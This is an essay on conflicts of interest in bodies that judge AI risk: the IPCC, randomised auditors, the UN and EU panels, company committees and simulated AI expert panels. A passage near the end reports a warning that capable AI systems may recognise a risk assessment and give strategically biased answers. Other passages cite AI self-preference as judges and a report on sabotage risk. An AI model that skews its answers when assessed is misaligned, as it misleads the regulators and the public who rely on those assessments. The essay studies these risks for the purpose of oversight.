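The council's review, *Climate Change Assessments*, noted that people had questioned the outside business roles of the IPCC's chair and authors' reviews of their own work. The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its authors or leaders, and the council recommended a strict one. The council also asked lead authors to document that they had considered a range of scientific views, which is a more direct check on authors who ignore their rivals than a conflict-of-interest policy.

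The IPCC's 2011 policy distinguishes a conflict of interest, where someone could gain personally, from bias, which means a strongly held point of view. A scientist who holds a strong view but has nothing to gain from it has no conflict under this policy. The IPCC manages bias by choosing author teams with a balance of perspectives. It therefore treats strong views as normal, though the chest physicians would have called them an intellectual conflict.

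A dispute that began in the same year shows why the distinction can be hard to apply. The IPCC announced its report on renewable energy by saying that renewables could meet close to 80% of the world's energy needs by 2050. That figure came from the most optimistic of the four scenarios, out of 164, that the report examined in depth. Sven Teske of Greenpeace had led the study behind the scenario and was a lead author of the chapter that assessed it. Critics said that a campaigner had reviewed his own work. Defenders answered that a peer-reviewed journal had published the study, that he was one of several authors, and that the report also covered much lower scenarios.

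Both sides were partly right. The chapter's readers could see the full range, but most people saw only the announcement. Recusing him from the chapter's discussion of his scenario would not have prevented that, because the problem was the choice of headline.

Balance also works better on a large project. The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors, who answered more than 78,000 review comments, so an author attached to one model met plenty of opposition. A five-person committee with two builders has too few other members to offset their views. Rules about authors also don't address pressure from governments, which approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. Jackson and colleagues warn that a similar body for AI would face such pressure, and say that the IPCC's reports have tended to understate how fast the climate would change.

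### Drawing the evaluators by lot

A company that chooses its own evaluator can avoid the strict ones, and an evaluator who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements suggested that 59% did.

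The researchers worked with the state's regulator and 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution.

This is stronger evidence than any of the studies of medical committees, because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random. But the system combined several changes, and random assignment may have mattered less than the central fund or the repeat measurements. An AI risk estimate also usually has nothing that a second engineer could remeasure, so the lesson applies best to tests of an AI system's capabilities, which another team can repeat.

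Jackson and colleagues list random assignment among the research priorities for AI risk modeling. This would help only if the pool of evaluators were large and varied. If 12 of the 20 people in a pool depend on AI developers for most of their income, a random panel of five will have a majority of such members about 70% of the time. The organisers could instead draw a fixed number from each group, but they would have to classify everyone, and advocates could dispute the classifications.

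### The bodies that judge AI risk

As of early October 2026, four kinds of body have a prominent part in judging AI risk, and they treat interested experts very differently.

The International AI Safety Report began after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair it. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and several international organisations advise the writers, and staff of AI companies comment on drafts, but the chair and writers have full discretion over the content. The report summarises research and makes no policy recommendations.

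The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar task. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) require it to synthesise and analyse existing research, and to produce a yearly report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it. The Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members for three years from a list recommended by the Secretary-General. No more than two members may share an employer or a nationality, so one company's employees can hold at most 5% of the seats.

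The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of experts chosen by the Commission. The experts must be independent of any company that provides AI systems, and their declarations of interests are public. The panel can warn the Commission's AI Office about a systemic risk, and it helps develop methods for evaluating AI models. The Commission may also appoint panel members to evaluate a model.

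Developers also have committees of their own. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a new system's abilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Some developers add outside reviewers. Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage users' or developers' work included a review by METR, which agreed with the main conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning.

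| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel | OpenAI's advisory group (2025 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | European Commission | Company leadership |
| Who may sit | Independent experts write; company staff comment | Experts in a personal capacity, including company staff but not UN staff | Experts independent of AI providers | Company staff |
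| How members declare interests | The report lists affiliations | Members must disclose; no individual declarations in the July 2026 report | Public declarations | No public declarations |
| Who settles the text | Chair and writers | The panel | The panel, under the Commission's rules | The group advises; leadership decides |
| How dissent appears | The text describes disagreements among researchers | A general note that no member endorses every point | The Act prescribes no form | The company doesn't publish votes |
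| Work on risk models | Reviews evidence | Reviews evidence | Can advise on evaluation methods and evaluate AI models | Judges evidence for the company's own decisions |

None of these bodies has the specific job of comparing and combining rival risk models. The EU panel comes closest among the public ones, since companies that sign the European code of practice must model severe risks and report to the AI Office, which can ask the panel for advice. Government testers haven't settled whether they need risk models at all. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which describes discussions in a network of ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU, lists the use of risk models in evaluations as an open question.

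The builder's vote therefore matters most inside companies, where the people who judge the evidence also work for the organisation that made the AI system. An outside reviewer helps, but a company that chooses its reviewer is much like a Gujarati plant that chose its auditor. The European code calls for companies to have independent evaluators test their most capable models. One exception applies when a company has searched for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. Because so few evaluators are available, that exception could matter a great deal.

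### Is the UN panel independent?

The UN could have adopted a stricter design. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government. Former employees could join, but current staff and well-paid consultants could not. Companies would give their views through an advisory council, and up to three experts with industry ties could join each working group, so their knowledge would be available during drafting.

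To make dissent visible, Morse and colleagues also proposed that any country on a 40-member council could add a dissenting footnote. Two-thirds of the council could change the experts' wording. This would stop one country from blocking a report, but it would also let 27 governments overrule the scientists. The UN left out both the proposed ban on industry ties and the council's power over the text.

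The United Nations relied on disclosure, and negotiators strengthened that duty as they drafted the resolution. A June draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. By July, a later draft (United Nations, 2025) required disclosure but dropped that phrase. The final resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and to keep disclosing them after appointment. It doesn't require the declarations to be published, and it has no rule on recusal.

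When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United States objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel, the Inquirer reported. The Secretary-General said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Ukraine supported the panel but worried about a conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*.

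*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) complained that the panel's report, published in July, contained no declarations of individual members' interests. The report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not disclose how much they gave or on what conditions. It also warned against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, but drew heavily on evidence from developers. Tucker and colleagues said that none of this was evidence of capture.

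They also objected that the report understated disagreement among the panel's members. With only a note that no member endorses every point, readers can't tell whether one member or nineteen rejected a particular claim. They asked the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, its members' declarations of interests and records of its deliberations. They also asked it to set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules for recusal. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps its authors' forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

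The panel doesn't appear to have replied directly. The United Nations' *FAQ*, which predates the criticism, gives the official case for the panel's independence. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests, the secretariat doesn't direct their scientific work, and their findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The last point answers one of the critics' questions, because it means governments don't approve the text line by line as they do at the IPCC. Members may disclose more in private than in public, but readers can't tell who checks the declarations or what happens when someone has a conflict.

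One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN body that proposed the panel, and the website that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both facts in a few lines, so readers can take them into account.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the definition of AI in the UN panel's report leaves out the people who build it, and that this reflects the outlook of Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. He infers this from the wording and from Bengio's other work. Without records of the drafting, neither he nor the panel's defenders can show how 40 people arrived at the definition. Bengio also has a role in the International AI Safety Report, so agreement between that report and the UN panel is weaker evidence than it would be if the two had nobody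 in common.

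## Can AI systems take the place of human members?

Committees struggle to find people who understand AI risk models and have no stake in one. Some researchers have therefore tried filling a panel with AI systems, which have no career, salary or published estimate to protect.

In a simulated panel, an organiser usually prompts one large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to answer as several different experts. For a question about malware, one prompt might describe a defender with ten years' experience of detecting attacks, another a specialist who takes malware apart, and a third an intelligence analyst. Each "persona" receives the same evidence and gives an estimate with reasons. Another copy of the model acts as mediator and summarises the answers without attributing them. The personas then revise their estimates, as in a human Delphi, and the organiser takes the mean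 or median.

### Nine experts and five personas

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents nine risk models, which required thousands of estimates of how AI would help attackers. A human panel supplied the estimates for only one model. For the other eight, the researchers used five personas of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI system made by Anthropic, and one cybersecurity expert checked the results for implausible figures. The personas answered only once, because a second round had made little difference in early trials.

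The researchers also ran the personas on the ransomware model that the nine human experts had worked on. The simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined. If one panel's estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are each half of another's, its estimate of total damage is one-eighth as large. In some comparisons, the human experts estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated panel did.

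The personas also disagreed less than the people did, and they sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI system. That makes little sense, because the researchers had defined the more capable system as able to do everything the weaker one could.

Narrow ranges could also lower the estimated mean, even when the best guess stayed the same. The researchers calculated the mean of a quantity such as damage as roughly (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6. Suppose damage without AI ranges from zero to $10 million, with a best guess of $1 million, so the mean is $2.3 million. If a persona estimating the damage with AI keeps the best guess but narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, the mean falls to $1 million. Partly for this reason, the AI systems of 2025 appeared to reduce the total risk in two of the nine risk models.

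### Testing a panel without knowing the answer

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels more thoroughly. Since nobody knows the true values of the risks, they looked for properties that any reliable panel should have: accuracy on similar questions with known answers, sensitivity to evidence, and some agreement with human experts.

For the accuracy test, they used three sets of hacking exercises on which other researchers had already scored various AI systems. They hid one score at a time and asked five personas to estimate it from the remaining scores and descriptions of the systems. Panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for always guessing the average of the other scores. The personas' ranges were less reliable, containing the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending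 on the exercises.

The panels did respond to evidence. On one set of exercises, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.97 with full information and −0.22 when the researchers hid the names of the systems and the exercises. (A negative correlation is what uninformed guessing produces here. Hiding a high score lowers the average of the others, so a panel that guesses near that average will be too low exactly when the truth is high.)

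Most of the improvement came from revealing the AI systems' names, so the test mainly shows that language models contain good information about which systems are better at hacking. This is weak evidence that they can estimate how criminals will behave, just as answers to benchmark questions are weak evidence that human experts can.

The simulated panels were close to the human groups on some estimates but not others. In the malware pilot described earlier, the two human groups' estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from human group A by only 5 points, and the Opus panel by 12.8. On the ransomware model, the simulated panels' probabilities were again close to the human ones, but their quantities were not. These comparisons use the median estimates for the most capable AI system considered.

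| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Yearly attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives 12,000 attempts a year for the human panel, about 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus. A committee could multiply its damage figure by nearly 19 by choosing Opus instead of GPT-5.1. Both panels mentioned the same obstacles to growth, such as police action and a saturated market, so the committee could not have decided which to believe by reading their reasons.

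Fritz also co-wrote the cyber study that supplied the ransomware comparison, so this test of the study's idea of using simulated experts was not fully independent.

### Do AI systems gain from discussion?

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) put small language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into groups of three. Each model answered alone, then exchanged short messages with the other two for up to ten rounds, having been told to try to reach agreement. The groups estimated the number of disks in a jar, judged scientific papers, looked for sabotage in records of an AI system's work, and forecast results at the 2026 football World Cup.

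Discussion improved on the average of the group's first answers in all four tasks. In the jar task, that average was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.8, and the agreed answer by a factor of about 2.5. In the football task, pooling the groups' agreed forecasts gave better results than pooling the separate ones for 31 of 44 events. The pooled forecasts did about as well as a real-money betting market, even though the language models had no recent news about the teams.

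The researchers repeated the jar and paper tasks with three copies of the same language model, and discussion no longer helped. This fits the earlier finding that a second round added little when all five personas came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Different job descriptions don't seem to provide the variety that makes discussion useful. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that personas of the same language model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and only 0.5 points after the mediator's summary. The same persona on two different language models still differed by 4.4 points.

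Mixing language models has limits too. In three of the four tasks, the best single model was more accurate than the mixed groups. But Google's model was best at the jar and football tasks and worst at the other two. An organiser could not have known in advance which model to use, and for an AI risk estimate wouldn't know afterwards either.

All but three of the 1,244 mixed groups reached agreement, so a group's agreement is almost no evidence of whether its answer is right.

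### Errors that AI systems share

If the errors of five personas have a correlation of 0.9, their average is about as reliable as that of 1.1 independent experts. Using language models from several companies should lower the correlation, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models tend to make more similar mistakes. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

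When language models make the same mistakes, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often outvoted the models that were right.

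Something similar happened on the simulated ransomware panels. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay, with an average payment of $550,000. Panelists then had to give the average ransom, but the briefing didn't make clear whether to count victims who pay nothing. The human experts left those victims out, as the researchers intended. Four of the five personas on each panel included them and started from about $165,000.

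The fifth persona on the Opus panel first answered $575,000, then cut its answer to $275,000 after the mediator reported that one estimate was much higher than the rest. It said it made the change because it was an outlier. The persona had no reputation to protect, but the result was the same as when an expert gives in to the group. The fifth GPT-5.1 persona kept its figure and correctly explained that the others had probably read the question differently.

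### Do AI judges favour their own answers?

A committee might also use AI systems to judge the written case for each risk model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, as judges of medical answers. Each model answered 620 questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight favoured their own answers, and revealing which model had written each answer slightly reduced the effect.

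Earlier evidence that language models favour their own answers was partly misleading. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pointed out that a model that can't answer a question may also be bad at judging answers to it. They therefore compared a judge's support for its own wrong answers with its support for other systems' wrong answers. In one test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35% chance of being the better answer, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other systems' wrong answers. About half of the earlier results they re-examined were no longer statistically significant.

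The medical study avoids part of this problem by comparing how different judges rank the same answer, but it can't show why the judges differ. A language model whose training favours one treatment will recommend that treatment and then give high ranks to answers that recommend it, whoever wrote them. Such a model is more like a builder who sincerely trusts familiar assumptions than one who is promoting her own work.

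Authorship labels can themselves bias AI judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task with no correct answer and found that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know who had made each choice. Labelling a choice as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, even when the label was false. A committee should therefore hide authorship, but the medical results suggest that this won't always be enough. It should also ask builders which AI systems helped write their risk models, and avoid using those systems as judges.

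### Advocacy by the organiser

The person who writes the prompts can change an AI panel's estimates without having to persuade it. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the ransom question to exclude victims who don't pay, the GPT-5.1 panel's first median estimate for the least capable AI system rose from $180,000 to $575,000. They were correcting an unintentional ambiguity, but an advocate writing the prompts could exploit one to move the estimates in their favor.

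Running the ransomware panel once with GPT-5.1 cost about $11 and took 11 minutes, so a builder could try 20 reasonable wordings for about $220 and submit only the highest result. If the results vary randomly, typically by 5 points, the highest of 20 will be about 9 points above their average. A builder could not do this with a human panel that takes months to convene.

A regulator can prevent most of this distortion by fixing the prompts, the choice of AI systems and the number of runs before anyone sees a result. It could let the builders of rival risk models each propose a prompt wording, run all of them and publish every answer. If the wordings lead to different decisions, the regulator learns that the question is unclear.

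### AI systems that estimate the risk of AI

Jackson and colleagues use the term "epistemic circularity" for the problem that the AI systems making the estimates are built in much the same way as the systems they are assessing. If their training data understate what AI can do, their estimates probably will too. The workshop paper also warns that more capable systems may recognise when they are part of a risk assessment and give strategically biased answers. Developers also control the training, so a company could influence an estimate of its own product's risk without having anyone on the panel.

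There are two reasons to doubt that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low estimates were strategic. First, Opus 4.1 comes from the same company and gave much higher figures than the human experts, although the prompts were different. Second, simulated panels also gave low estimates on a subject in which no AI system has an obvious stake. Both the GPT-5.1 and Opus panels estimated that melting ice sheets would raise the sea by about 65 millimetres by 2050 under strong warming, while the human experts' median was 120. But neither study was designed to detect strategic answers, so neither can rule them out.

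Organisers could test for bias directly and fairly simply by asking AI systems from several developers to estimate the risk from each developer's product, using the same evidence. If each system gave its own developer's product a lower risk estimate than the other systems did, that would reveal a bias. Repeating the test without product names would show whether the names caused the bias, if organisers also supplied capability scores to replace the information the names provide. This test would miss a bias that all AI systems share. To look for one, organisers could compare AI and human forecasts of near-term events, some involving AI and some not.

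### The case for using them anyway

Defenders of simulated panels can reply that the alternative is often no panel, since few of the experts invited to the ransomware study agreed to take part. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* argues that AI systems that only matched human forecasters would still be useful, because researchers could collect far more estimates.

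Organisers can also rerun a simulated panel when the evidence changes. When Lorenz and Fritz added newer measurements of the ice sheets, the GPT-5.1 panel's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. Lorenz and Fritz could also investigate the ransom error by reading the text the AI systems had generated while working towards an answer, which is rarely possible with people. The Opus personas' published reasons didn't mention the $165,000 starting point, so a committee that kept only those reasons would have missed it.

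Jackson and colleagues note that policymakers may trust human experts more even where AI systems forecast just as well, and they recommend combining the two. For example, an organiser with 50 values to estimate could run panels on several companies' AI systems, then ask human experts to estimate ten of them, chosen at random, without seeing the AI figures. If the two sets of estimates agreed on probabilities but not on the number of attackers, as they did for ransomware, the experts could spend their remaining time on quantities such as the number of attackers.
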